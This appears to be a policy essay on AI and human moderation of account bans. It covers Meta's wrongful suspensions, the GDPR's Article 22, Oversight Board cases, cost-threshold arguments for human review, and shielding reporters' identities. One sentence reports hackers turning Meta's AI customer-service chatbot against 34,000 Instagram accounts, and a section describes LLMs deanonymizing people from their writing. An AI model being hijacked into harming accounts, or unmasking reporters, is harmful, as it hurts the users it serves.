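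Meta apologised and called the suspension an error. It first blamed unusually frequent posting, sharing or commenting. A day later it said a tool using Anthropic's Claude had been reading profiles and posts at about four times the usual rate, which looked like bot traffic. The New Republic's *Meta Defends Blocking No Kings' Instagram in the Middle of Event* reports that an automated re-review restored the account after an hour, and that the organisers did not accept the explanation. Nobody had accused the organisers of posting anything forbidden, so a rule about what users may post would not have protected them.

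The Oversight Board (2026) asked why Meta had not included the account in cross-check, a programme that lets the company designate important civic accounts for human review before acting against them. It also criticised Meta for wrongly enforcing its fraud rules against the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, during an election period.

Lists like cross-check help well-known organisations, but a platform knows less about a baker who takes all her Christmas orders through Instagram. It could treat a short suspension as low-impact by default, but require a person's approval if the account sells goods, belongs to a candidate or is promoting an event in the next few days. The player in the Saturday case would lose little from an overnight suspension, unless he also runs the account his team checks to find out where to meet.

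### The legal line in the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, contains a similar distinction. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation does not define "similarly significant", but its recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

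The right has three exceptions. A company may make such a decision automatically if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

The contract exception matters most for bans. A platform could argue that it cannot enforce its terms of service on hundreds of millions of accounts without automatic bans. If a court agreed, Article 22 would entitle the player to human review only after the ban. The proposed rule that only people may impose serious sanctions is stricter.

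Calling a machine's output a mere score does not necessarily exempt a company from Article 22. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a lender a low score for a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could deny making a decision, while the lender might be unable to explain the score.

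The closest parallel in moderation is a small website that buys scores from an outside service. If its staff suspend nearly every user whose post scores above 0.7 for threats, the service's score of 0.71 for the Saturday post could count as a decision, even though an employee suspended the user. SCHUFA applies less directly to a platform that calculates its own scores, where the issue is whether the moderator really decides. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities require review by someone with the authority and competence to change the result, so routine approval isn't enough. A provisional label that only puts a case in a queue should normally fall outside Article 22.

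Dutch courts have applied Article 22 to restricted accounts. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. It found that the decisions were automated and significantly affected the drivers, and that the human involvement Uber described was little more than symbolic. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court applied Article 22 to a hidden restriction that X had placed on the account that Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, used for his work.

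In both cases the account mattered to someone's livelihood. A court is less certain to find the same for a player who uses Instagram only to joke with friends, although he would have a good argument if a permanent ban meant losing years of photographs and messages.

### Instagram's 43.7 million terminations

Instagram terminated 43.7 million accounts in the EU in the first half of 2025, and Meta classed 92% of these terminations as automated. The figures below come from Meta's transparency report for that period, except for the third row and the percentages, which are calculated from the reported figures.

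| Ground | Terminations | Automated | Share automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account Integrity | 37,226,077 | 36,985,600 | 99.4% |
| Fraud and Deception | 170,708 | 160,705 | 94.1% |
| All other grounds | 6,351,240 | 3,218,389 | 50.7% |
| Total | 43,748,025 | 40,364,694 | 92.3% |

A spam operator can open thousands of accounts in a day, so these numbers do not mean that software banned 40 million people. Closing those spam accounts does not cut anyone off from their friends. According to BusinessGhana's *Meta to crackdown on ‘unoriginal’ content*, Meta acted on 1 billion fake Facebook accounts worldwide in the first three months of 2025.

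Accounts counted under "Account Integrity" are not necessarily fake. The policy covers accounts that persistently break the rules, have a clear violating purpose or are used to evade earlier bans. Meta now covers fake accounts in a separate policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, and impersonation and underage users in another, *Authentic Identity Representation*. An older policy from 2024 combined account integrity with authentic identity, and the transparency report does not define the category or break it down. Accounts used to evade bans could make up much of the total, since spammers tend to open new accounts when their old ones are closed.

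The category includes some real people. Meta cited the Account Integrity policy when it banned the man in the Oversight Board's first account case, described below. If 1% of the automated terminations in the category affected ordinary users, that would be about 370,000 people in six months, counting both justified and mistaken bans.

The other grounds are more likely to include bans for what someone posted, and Meta classed about half of the terminations under those grounds as automated. Across all grounds, the terminations it did not class as automated came to about 19,000 a day. If a person reviewed each of these separately, many of the reviews must have been short, though staff may have closed groups of linked accounts together.

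Automation is even more common for sanctions that affect income. Meta restricted 298,589 publishers and creators on Instagram from earning money, all of them automatically, and recorded no complaints. It is hard to believe that nobody objected, so these users probably had no complaint route that Meta counted. Meta also cut off 2.3 million Facebook and Instagram users from part of the service, such as their advertising account, and 99% of these decisions were automated. Many of these sanctions are high-impact by the income test, but a platform that reserved only permanent bans for human decision would leave all of them to software.

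### The Oversight Board's first account case

The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), published on 4 June, is its first decision on banning an entire account. The case concerns a man whose Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers. He posted two pictures of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face and called her a "whore" in a third post. Meta also sent the Board two of his posts about other people, one with an anti-gay slur and one that showed a couple apparently having oral sex on public transport and called for their deportation. According to Meta's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), all five posts appeared between December 2024 and July 2025.

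Meta did not review the two threats promptly. The journalist complained to Meta employees she knew, who twice passed her complaint to internal teams. After the first review, Meta removed only the post with the insult. In the second, it found the threats and permanently disabled the account, which was also close to the limit for an automatic ban. The journalist told the Board that the man had stalked her offline and had a history of violence.

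The Board upheld the ban. It has protected figurative threats in other cases, but it found no sign that the bullseye pictures were figurative. It regarded the large following mainly as a danger, because followers had joined in the threats. Many earlier warnings and restrictions had not changed the man's behaviour, and the Board concluded that a permanent ban was the least intrusive way to keep the journalist safe. The Saturday post would be a harder case, since its words have an ordinary innocent meaning.

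The Board thought Meta had reached the right result but was much more critical of how it got there. A journalist without contacts at the company would have had no recourse. The delay was also unfair to the man, who might have changed his behaviour if Meta had reacted sooner. The published rules were contradictory, since one page said a 30-day restriction on posting applied after five strikes and another said ten. Reviewers had only broad criteria, such as "user behavior and recent activity", for deciding whether a single violation justified a ban.

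Instagram also lacked penalties between mild and severe. Facebook can suspend an account for a limited time, but Meta told the Board that it does not do this on Instagram when someone breaks a content rule. Meta had restricted the man's account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, but the restrictions only stopped him from broadcasting live, and his threats were in ordinary posts. Only accounts with more than 1,000 followers can broadcast live, so the penalty has no effect on many users. Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* notes that Instagram can also drop an account from recommendations.

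The Board suggested a read-only mode, in which users keep their accounts but cannot post for a set period. It also suggested long but temporary suspensions for very serious violations with mitigating circumstances. These options would help reviewers who are unsure. For the Saturday post, a reviewer could make the player's account read-only until Sunday while checking the fixture list, instead of choosing between a permanent ban and only removing the post.

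More than 750 public comments met the Board's conditions. Most came from users who did not understand why they had lost their accounts or thought the stated reason was wrong. Many had been accused of posting child sexual exploitation material. Some wrote that strangers had taken over their accounts. Others wrote that they could not download their content or that even their appeals seemed automated.

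The Board proposed five principles for all social media companies:

- Publish clear rules on permanent bans, including the number of strikes that leads to one.
- Give banned users detailed reasons, including any role that automation or a government request played.
- Share information with other platforms about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence.
- Offer fair and effective appeals.
- Report how many accounts were disabled under each rule, and whether a single violation or accumulated strikes led to the ban.

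The last principle would clear up much of what is unclear in Instagram's figures. The third principle carries a risk that the Board does not discuss. If one platform wrongly labels the player as a violent threat and shares that label with others, he could lose accounts on services where he never posted the joke. Under the fifth test, sharing such a label is a high-impact step and needs at least as much care as the ban.

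Because the case was a pilot, the Board made no formal recommendations, so Meta's duty to respond is unclear. WMAR-2 News, a Baltimore television station, reported after the decision that Meta had 60 days to respond formally and had not yet done so. In *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, Board member Michael McConnell credits Meta with launching an AI support assistant before the decision that helps users see why their content was removed and track their appeals.

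Meta has referred another ban to the Board. According to the Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), announced on 2 December, the account had no posts. Its profile picture showed leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist organisation, and its name contained a racial slur. Two users reported it, and a human reviewer found that the picture broke the rules. If someone had shared the same image as a post, Meta would have removed only the image. It disabled the account because it treated the profile picture as a statement of the account's purpose. A person was involved in this case, but it is still open whether a permanent ban was proportionate.

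### Complaints about wrongful bans

Press reports in 2026 described bans that were much harder to defend. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises several cases from The New York Times. In one, Camille Hanson and her husband taught English through accounts with nearly a million followers. In March, Meta flagged the accounts for deletion, alleging fraud and deception. A week later it rejected her appeal and told her she could not ask for another review. The couple lost their income and their means of reaching customers.

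Hackers took over the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who has run the organisation JuneteenthNY for 17 years, and Meta deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but recovered the accounts only after the Times intervened. In Maryland, Meta similarly accused Amy Kline, a private tutor, and Mackenzie Blake, a student who sometimes works at a preschool. Neither got a clear explanation, and both regained access after WMAR-2 News contacted the company.

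Bans for child exploitation are severe by almost every test. An accusation could end the career of someone who works with children, even if the platform tells nobody else about it. Users also get no earlier warning, because one violation of this kind is enough for a ban under Meta's *Disabling accounts* policy. The policy is reasonable when the accusation is true, but someone can also lose their account because of a single false positive.

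The cases show that Meta has banned people wrongly and that its ordinary appeals did not always correct the mistake. The restorations are fairly strong evidence of this, since a company that still believed a user had posted child exploitation material would be unlikely to restore the account just because a journalist contacted it. Rodney's case may involve a different kind of error. If the hackers posted illegal material, the system may have classified it correctly but punished the wrong person. A better classifier would not prevent that error, but a reviewer who checked for a recent login from an unknown device might.

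Press reports do not establish how often wrongful bans happen. Reporters choose striking cases, and people whom Meta banned correctly may also claim to be innocent, but most people who lose an account never contact a newspaper. The petition that WMAR-2 News mentions had more than 65,000 signatures, but anyone can sign a petition, and many wronged users will never have heard of it. In Portugal, 54 of 98 complaints under the Digital Services Act concerned suspensions, restrictions or removals, according to The Portugal Post (2026). That is a share of complaints, so it does not measure how often Meta wrongly bans users.

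Meta's reply has the same weakness. A spokesman said that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that older tools had issued the five bans the Times asked about. A 13% reduction could mean that the error rate fell from 10% to 8.7% or from 1% to 0.87%, but he did not give the original rate. He also did not separate wrongful bans from wrongly removed posts. To find the rate of wrongful bans, Meta would have to audit a random sample of banned accounts that belong to real people and publish the results separately for each accusation.

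## The argument for reserving serious sanctions to people

If Meta's new tools really do make fewer mistakes than its staff, pointing out that machines make mistakes is not enough to justify having a person approve every permanent ban. The full argument for that rule has five premises:

1. At a large enough scale, some decisions are certain to be wrong.
2. A wrongful serious sanction costs far more than a wrongful label.
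3. The facts that decide a case often lie outside the platform's record.
4. A model repeats its errors across similar cases.
5. Someone must be able to give reasons for a serious sanction and answer for it.

The conclusion is that people should decide on serious sanctions such as permanent bans, loss of income and referrals to the police. Some of the premises count against human reviewers as much as against machines.

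### Testing the premises

Some errors are certain, whoever decides. A platform that bans a million people and is right 99.9% of the time bans 1,000 of them wrongly, whether people or AI make the decisions. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* includes a manual check of posts moderated by Bluesky, a social network that uses both people and AI to moderate. Two researchers judged 83.7% of the posts unsafe, so by their standard about one in six was harmless.

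A wrongful ban does more harm than a wrong label for most people, though not for the operator of a spam bot. If a model wrongly labels the Saturday post a threat, a moderator loses a few minutes, but a player who is wrongly banned could lose years of photographs and messages. However, letting a user stay can also do harm. The man who posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face had also stalked her offline, she said.

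The Saturday post is hard to judge only because facts are missing. Missing facts also mattered in a case the Oversight Board decided in 2024, about a video of a Pakistani politician who called in parliament for the "hanging" of public officials, himself included. Meta's experts concluded that the video broke no rule, and the Board agreed. People also find it hard to judge what an author means. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026), annotators agreed less when a criterion depended on the author's stance.

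But a human reviewer who sees only the post has to guess too, and an LLM could ask the player what he meant. So the premise supports letting users reply before a permanent ban and giving the reviewer, human or LLM, a way to look things up. It supports reserving the decision to people only if people are better than an LLM at noticing that a fact is missing or at judging the user's answer.

When a model repeats the same error, it can make a large number of wrongful decisions more likely without raising the expected number. Suppose 500 amateur players each post "You are finished on Saturday" as a joke, and any reviewer has a 10% chance of misreading it. If 500 reviewers each judge one post independently, they will misread about 50, and almost certainly between 30 and 70. A model with the same 10% chance of misreading the phrase will judge every post the same way, so there is a 10% chance that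 all 500 decisions are wrong. The expected number of errors is 50 in both cases.

Such errors often affect people who have something in common, such as a language. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights organisation, cites leaked Meta documents reporting that algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. The figure is several years old, and it is unclear what the 77% is a share of.

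On the other hand, repeated errors are easier to correct, since one change to the model could fix all 500 cases, but only if someone makes that change. In the Colombian police cartoon case, 210 successful appeals did not get the image removed from Meta's bank. Human reviewers can also share errors, because they follow the same guidelines. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) reports that Meta trained its LLMs partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, which may have passed some of those errors on to the models.

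The premise about reasons is weaker on giving reasons for a ban than on answering for it. An LLM can write reasons, and although these may misdescribe how it reached the decision, people also rationalise their decisions. It is harder to see how a model could answer for a ban, whereas a person can hear the user's objection, admit a mistake and lose their job over it.

One objection is that the law already holds the platform responsible, whoever made the decision. Another is that a contractor with a few minutes per case and no say over the rules can't meaningfully answer for a ban, and might only take the blame for managers' bad rules. AI also isn't always the reason users get no explanation. In WMAR-2 News' *Locked out of Instagram or Facebook?*, Mackenzie Blake, the student accused of child exploitation, says Meta told her it could not give details for "privacy and security reasons". A human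 reviewer bound by the same policy would not have told her more. The premise therefore holds only if a person has the authority to explain and reverse the ban, and the company lets them use it.

### The threshold rule

The premise about costs leads to a rule for when a platform should act. Let *p* be the probability that a post or account breaks the rules, C<sub>wrong</sub> the cost of acting against one that doesn't, and C<sub>miss</sub> the cost of failing to act against one that does. Correct decisions cost nothing.

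- expected cost of acting = (1 − *p*) × C<sub>wrong</sub>
- expected cost of not acting = *p* × C<sub>miss</sub>

Acting is better if (1 − *p*) × C<sub>wrong</sub> is less than *p* × C<sub>miss</sub>. Solving for *p* gives

*p* > C<sub>wrong</sub> / (C<sub>wrong</sub> + C<sub>miss</sub>).

The general form of this rule comes from *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), which notes that it can be rational to refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate. The costs below are invented.

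| Action | C<sub>wrong</sub> | C<sub>miss</sub> | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a post | 1 | 5 | 0.17 |
| Ban a user permanently | 50 | 5 | 0.91 |

With a probability of 0.71, the platform should hide the Saturday post but not ban the player.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so costs of 100 and 500 for hiding a post would give the same threshold. But if failing to ban a violent stalker costs 500, the threshold for a ban falls to 0.09, and about 91% of the users who only just reach it would be innocent. If a platform counts only its own loss from a wrongful ban, say 2 instead of 50, the threshold falls to 0.29, low enough that the player loses his account.

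Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. If the platform has already hidden the post, a ban prevents only the harm the user might still do. If that harm is 1 instead of 5, the threshold for a ban rises to 0.98.

The rule also works only if the model's scores are accurate probabilities. In Hu's test, the smallest correction for overconfidence was a temperature of 2.7. With that correction, a raw score would have to be about 0.998 for the true probability to be 0.91. The probability also depends on the share of posts that break the rules. Suppose a score of 0.91 is accurate in a queue of reports where 20% of posts break the rules. If 1% of all uploads break the rules, Elkan's formula for adjusting to a different share gives a probability of only 0.29 for an upload with the same evidence.

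None of this requires a human decision. The high cost of a wrongful ban justifies a higher threshold, and software could ban everyone whose calibrated probability exceeds 0.91. To justify human review, the argument has to compare an automatic ban with asking a person, as learned deferral does. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a case study of environmental AI, makes this comparison with a different cost for each kind of error. If a review costs *R* and the reviewer is wrong with probability *e*, then

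expected cost of review = *R* + *e* × [(1 − *p*) × C<sub>wrong</sub> + *p* × C<sub>miss</sub>].

Suppose *R* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.95. An automatic ban has an expected loss of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, and review has a lower expected loss as long as the reviewer is wrong less than about 28% of the time. Hiding a post automatically has an expected loss of only 0.05, which is less than *R*, so review is a waste. This comparison is a better argument for having people decide on bans than the threshold alone.

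The argument weakens as the model improves. If *p* is 0.98, the reviewer has to be wrong less than about 8% of the time to save more than they cost, and above 0.99 even a perfect reviewer costs more than they save. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) found a similar limit in tests on problems such as loan defaults and equipment failures, where, under its standard settings, human review saved money only if reviewers' error rate was below 18%. The limit for moderation could be quite different.

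### What rights organisations ask for

Two of EFF's eight recommendations come close to the proposed rule. One is that automation should help human moderators, not replace them, for example by flagging posts and ordering the queue while people handle sensitive cases. The other is that human moderators should decide appeals promptly and users should be able to supply context. EFF also recommends that companies disclose when they use automation, audit it for bias, check their outside vendors and publish assessments of how their moderation affects human rights.

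The last two recommendations are that governments should not require automated moderation and should not try to dictate platforms' technical choices to favour or disfavour particular expression. A law banning automatic suspensions would have to be consistent with the second recommendation.

EFF also endorses the Santa Clara Principles, a set of moderation standards that civil society groups drew up. The principles allow automated processes to suspend accounts, with or without human review, if there is "sufficiently high confidence" in the quality and accuracy of those processes.

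The *Joint Declaration on AI, Freedom of Expression and Media Freedom* warns that AI moderation can lead to over-removal, discrimination and censorship. It was adopted in October 2025 by the officials responsible for free expression at the United Nations, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, the Organization of American States and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. The declaration says companies should offer appeals with a fixed time limit, and make human oversight available when the context or the severity of the measure calls for it. These recommendations concern the review of a sanction, so a platform could follow them and still ban people automatically.

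### The case against a human decision

Volume is the most obvious problem. Instagram terminated 43.7 million accounts in the EU in six months. If each reviewer worked 900 hours in that time and spent three minutes per account, checking them all would take about 2,400 full-time reviewers. Three minutes is very little time for a decision that could end a business, and at 30 minutes the number rises to about 24,000. Reports to the authorities are also numerous. According to Meta, Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent more than 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US clearing house, in the last three months of 2025, or about 28,000 a day.

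Some harm happens before a reviewer can act. A scammer who has taken over an account can message all of its owner's friends within minutes, and someone who broadcasts an attack live does much of the damage before a moderator opens the case. Reviewers may also miss the danger. Meta describes an account takeover that its AI stopped after detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. Each change looked harmless by itself to a person reviewing the account.

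Human reviewers are also inconsistent. When two of Meta's reviewers looked at the video of the Pakistani politician, one found a violation and the other did not. If either could have imposed a ban alone, the outcome would have depended on which reviewer got the case, and perhaps on how tired they were. LLMs can be inconsistent too, since small changes to a prompt may alter their labels, but a platform can keep the prompt the same and test the model on the same cases every week.

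Moderation also harms the people who do it. EFF accepts that the main benefit of automation is relief for moderators, many of whom review horrific material for little pay, with devastating effects on their mental health. It adds that people who train the models face similar conditions. Still, requiring a person to confirm every ban for child abuse images would make people look at many images that software could have handled.

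The argument from accuracy may be the strongest. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) suggests using human precision as the minimum for automated moderation. Once a model exceeds that minimum without missing more violations, requiring a person to decide leads to more wrongful bans. Supporters of the requirement would have to explain to the additional people wrongly banned why a human mistake was preferable.

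### Meta's claims for its new systems

Meta says its new systems are already more accurate in some areas. On 19 March 2026 it announced that it would introduce more advanced AI for enforcement over the next few years. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, Meta says it compares each system with its most experienced reviewers. It will switch to "AI-first enforcement" only when the technology has consistently beaten its existing systems in all tests. The new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas the old ones covered about 80 languages.

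All the results below are the company's own figures, and no outside body has confirmed them.

| Meta's claim | What the claim leaves open |
|---|---|
| AI stops 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught | How many harmless messages or accounts it also stops |
| AI finds twice as much forbidden adult solicitation as review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes | The original error rate, and how many mistakes were bans |
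| User reports about the most impersonated celebrities fell by over 80% | Whether less famous people benefit |
| Views of ads with scams and other serious violations fell by 7% | How many honest advertisers lost ads |
| LLMs make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations | The original rates, and the results for each sanction |

A Meta spokesman made the last claim in July, in reply to the reports of wrongful bans that Constantin summarises. According to heise online, the figures are averages from internal tests. Some employees have complained that Meta lacks adequate measures of the LLMs' performance, which the company denies.

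Even if the new systems make 13% fewer mistakes, they could do more harm overall. Suppose human reviewers make 900 wrongful removals and 100 wrongful bans, while the AI makes 720 wrongful removals and 150 wrongful bans on the same cases. The AI makes 870 mistakes instead of 1,000. But if a wrongful removal counts as 1 unit of harm and a wrongful ban counts as 50, the total harm rises from 5,900 to 8,220 units, or by 39%.

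Outside research offers limited evidence on Meta's claim. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) found that professional reviewers were more accurate than models such as GPT-4o, particularly in complex cases. Those models are now old, and the task was to decide which videos advertisers would want to avoid. The results therefore don't refute the claim, but they are a reason to ask for separate results on difficult cases.

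### Temporary measures and exceptions

Supporters of a human decision can answer the objection about speed by proposing that software act immediately but only temporarily. It could hide the Saturday post, stop the player from messaging his team-mate, or make his account read-only until a person reviews the case. A mistaken temporary measure does far less harm than a mistaken permanent ban, so the threshold rule allows temporary measures at a much lower probability.

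Platforms that route cases by score already automate first decisions and have people review borderline posts, where human review is most likely to change the outcome. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) models the harm from a wrong first decision as growing for as long as a post circulates without review. A temporary restriction therefore becomes more harmful as the queue gets longer.

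A temporary restriction needs a deadline, because a review backlog can otherwise turn it into an automatic ban. But if it ends automatically, a dangerous user could return to the platform before anyone has reviewed the case. A reasonable compromise is to end the restriction after a day or two unless a person renews it, and to review cases with possible physical danger first. EFF has reason to be sceptical about temporary arrangements, because in 2020 it asked platforms to treat their increased use of automation during the pandemic as temporary, and automation has since become permanent.

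Even a short restriction can be serious, as the No Kings suspension showed, so a person would still need to approve temporary measures against accounts that are clearly working to a deadline.

Spam networks are the usual exception to the rule. Meta says it took down 10.9 million accounts associated with scam centres in 2025, or about 30,000 a day, and few of their operators would have a good case for individual attention. Exempting such networks would also greatly reduce the number of reviewers needed. Without the "Account Integrity" category, which probably contains many spam accounts, about 6.5 million of Instagram's terminations remain. At 30 minutes each, reviewing them would take about 3,600 people instead of 24,000.

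The dispute is about who belongs to a network. Meta's systems wrongly classified the No Kings account as a bot, and Meta accused the Hansons, the English teachers, of fraud. An exception for anything labelled "fraud" would have covered them. A narrower exception could require evidence about the accounts, such as hundreds being created in an hour from the same device. Accounts with years of ordinary use would still go to a person.

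The other common exception covers exact matches of known illegal files, such as child abuse images. Here people have already judged the file, and making more people look at it does harm with little benefit. Shared or re-shared child abuse images and videos accounted for over 2 million of Meta's 2.6 million reports. But a match only establishes which file someone uploaded, and three problems remain:

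- The file may be in the bank by mistake, as the Colombian cartoon was.
- A hacker may have uploaded it. Constantin reports that in May 2026 hackers turned Meta's AI customer-service chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts.
- The uploader may have a legitimate purpose. This is rarely an issue with child abuse images, but a journalist or human rights group may share a terrorist video as evidence of a crime.

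EFF says hash matching has long posed risks to free expression. It quotes a 2020 Human Rights Watch warning that nobody can know how much potential evidence of serious crimes is disappearing. These objections are much weaker against removing the file than against punishing the uploader. Software could remove an exact match and lock the account at once. A person could then check for signs of hacking before making the ban permanent. A legal duty to report the material quickly may leave less time for such checks.

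### If the model made fewer mistakes than any reviewer

Suppose independent audits show that a new model makes fewer mistakes than the best human reviewer, in every language and every kind of case, and that its probabilities are well calibrated. Should a person still decide on permanent bans?

If the model made fewer errors than reviewers, the certainty of some errors and the serious harm of a wrongful ban would both favour the model. That harm had seemed the strongest reason to leave the decision to people. For example, if reviewers wrongly ban 2% of a million innocent users whose cases they examine, and the model wrongly bans 1%, another 10,000 users lose their accounts when people decide.

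The premise about missing facts would no longer be a reason to prefer people either. If the model does better even on cases like the Saturday post, it must be finding the relevant facts or using the available ones better than reviewers do. The player would still need a chance to explain himself, because the model might be right only when the user can tell it about the match.

Repeated errors would remain a concern, since a new version of the model or a bug like Meta's in late 2025 could affect millions of cases before the next audit. The best protection is for people to check a random sample of bans every day and stop the system if errors increase, which would not require them to decide each case.

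Only the premise about reasons and responsibility does not depend on accuracy. *TAR on Social Media* (2021) cites policy experts who consider complete automation socially undesirable however accurate the algorithms are. On this view, someone about to lose their livelihood or face a criminal accusation is entitled to have another person consider their case and take responsibility for the result. Critics can reply that most people would choose whichever option carried the lower risk of a wrongful ban. The player might well prefer a 1% risk from a machine to a 2% risk from a moderator.

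A platform may not have to choose between the model and a person, because it can require both to agree before it imposes a ban. Suppose there are 10,000 innocent users and 10,000 violators, and the model is wrong in 1% of cases and the reviewer in 2%. If their errors are independent, wrongful bans fall from 100 with the model alone to 2, while missed violators rise from 100 to 298. Using the earlier values of 50 units of harm for a wrongful ban and 5 for a missed violator, total harm falls from 5,500 to 1,590, before counting the cost of reviewing the 10,000 cases the model flags. The second check is worthwhile if each review costs less than the equivalent of about 0.39 units, or roughly 1/128 of the harm of a wrongful ban. The benefit shrinks if the reviewer tends to defer to the model.

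## Protecting the identity of the person who reports

A player who loses his account over "You are finished on Saturday" will probably want to know who reported him. Telling him could put that person in danger if the post was a real threat, but withholding the name also protects a reporter who lied about a post that was a joke.

### Anonymous, confidential and pseudonymous reports

A report whose sender is hidden from the reported user is usually confidential rather than anonymous, because the platform knows who sent it. People often call both kinds of report anonymous.

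| Kind of report | Who knows the reporter | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | Nobody | A web form sent without a name or account | The platform cannot easily ask questions or recognise a repeat liar |
| Confidential | The platform, which does not tell | A team-mate reports the post while logged in | One careless message can reveal the name |
| Pseudonymous | Reviewers see only a stable code | "Reporter 4821" | Someone who reads many reports under one code may guess the name |

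A platform can combine confidentiality with pseudonyms. It knows which accounts sent the twelve reports about the post, but it can store the names separately and show reviewers only codes.

If a reporter stays fully anonymous, the platform has no contact details and can't send the confirmation of receipt or the decision that the DSA requires for legal notices. A reference number would let the reporter look up the outcome. HateAid's *Rights without reach*, a test of five large platforms by a German group that advises people facing online abuse, found that Facebook and Instagram gave each report its own number, while the receipts from TikTok and X had none.

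### Fear of retaliation

The team-mate sees the player at training every week, so he has good reason to stay silent if he thinks the player will hear about his report. Husovec gives the example of women who report online harassment. He also describes a long debate in the DSA negotiations between those who wanted to name reporters to discourage abusive notices and those who feared that naming them would discourage honest ones.

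There is little evidence on how many reports fear prevents. HateAid says that Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok all require a full name on their forms for reporting illegal content and that this puts people off, but it did not measure how many gave up for that reason. It cites a user survey by another German organisation, das NETTZ, in which people abandoned 27% of the reports they had started on such forms. They often said they felt overwhelmed by the choices or did not know how to continue, so the survey does not show how much fear contributed.

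Some forms also contain warnings. YouTube has reporters swear "under penalty of perjury" that their information is accurate, and TikTok's form warns that the law may punish false reports. The DSA calls only for a statement that the reporter believes in good faith that the notice is accurate and complete.

Whether naming reporters would do more good than harm depends on whom it deters. Suppose a platform receives 100 honest reports and 20 false ones, and naming reporters would deter 20 of the honest reports and 10 of the false ones. The policy would be worthwhile only if a false report did more than twice as much harm as the loss of an honest one. The lost reports would also tend to be about the users people fear most.

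### How a report gives its author away

Removing the name from a report may not be enough to hide who made it. Suppose the platform tells a reported player on a team of 18 that the reporter was at training on Thursday. If only six team-mates were there, he has six suspects. If the platform adds that the reporter got a lift home with him, and he drove two of them, he has two. A detail that only one person knew would identify the reporter by itself.

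A reporter's writing style can also reveal who he is, for example if he always misspells the same word or uses a nickname that nobody else uses. Timing can too. If the reported player showed the post to one friend at 9:38 p.m. and a report arrived at 9:40, the time of the report is almost enough to identify the friend.

LLMs make such clues easier to use. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues tested whether LLMs could infer traits such as location, income and sex from people's Reddit comments. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. The correct answers came from human annotators who had studied the profiles, so the result mainly shows that a model can quickly and cheaply make inferences that a patient reader could already make.

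*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) tested identification more directly, by having LLMs match accounts belonging to the same person. In the best case, the LLMs found 68% of the matches at 90% precision, while the best method without LLMs found almost none. Those accounts contained much more text than a typical report, which may be only two sentences long. But the player has only 17 team-mates to choose from, and he knows them all.

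An LLM can also reveal a reporter by accident when it summarises a case. This invented explanation to the player contains no name:

> "A team-mate you drove home on Thursday says you told him he would be sorry he ever joined the club. He saw your post at 9:38 p.m. and reported it two minutes later."

It still narrows the search to two people, and the quoted remark probably settles which of them it was. A safer version would be:

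> "Your post shows a person with the words 'You are finished on Saturday'. We read this as a possible threat of violence because it names a day and seems to be aimed at the person in the picture. If you meant something else, please tell us what is happening on Saturday."

The second version tells the player what he has to answer, using only information from his own post. The most reliable way to produce such a text is to give the model that writes to the player only the post and the rule, not the reports. A separate model can summarise the reports for the moderator.

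Careful wording does not protect the person who reports a post if hardly anyone else saw it. If the player shared it in a private group with two other people, he will suspect both of them as soon as it disappears. The platform should not pretend that its software found the post, because the DSA requires it to disclose, where relevant, whether a notice led to the decision. It can warn anyone who reports such a post that the player may guess who did, so that they can decide whether to go ahead.

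### Three acts a rule might forbid

A rule that AI must not identify people who file reports could forbid it from inferring who sent an anonymous report, telling the reported person who sent a confidential one, or showing the sender's name to staff who don't need it.

A platform rarely needs to infer who sent an anonymous report, because the moderator has to establish what the post means. A platform that forbade such guesses could still look for mass reporting, since software can detect that nine accounts are acting together without identifying their owners. An exception would be reasonable for an anonymous report that reads "He is going to kill me on Saturday". The sender may need help, but a person should decide whether to look for them.

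Revealing the reporter's identity to the reported player is the most dangerous of the three acts. It is dangerous whether an employee or a program does it, so a ban that covers only AI would be too narrow.

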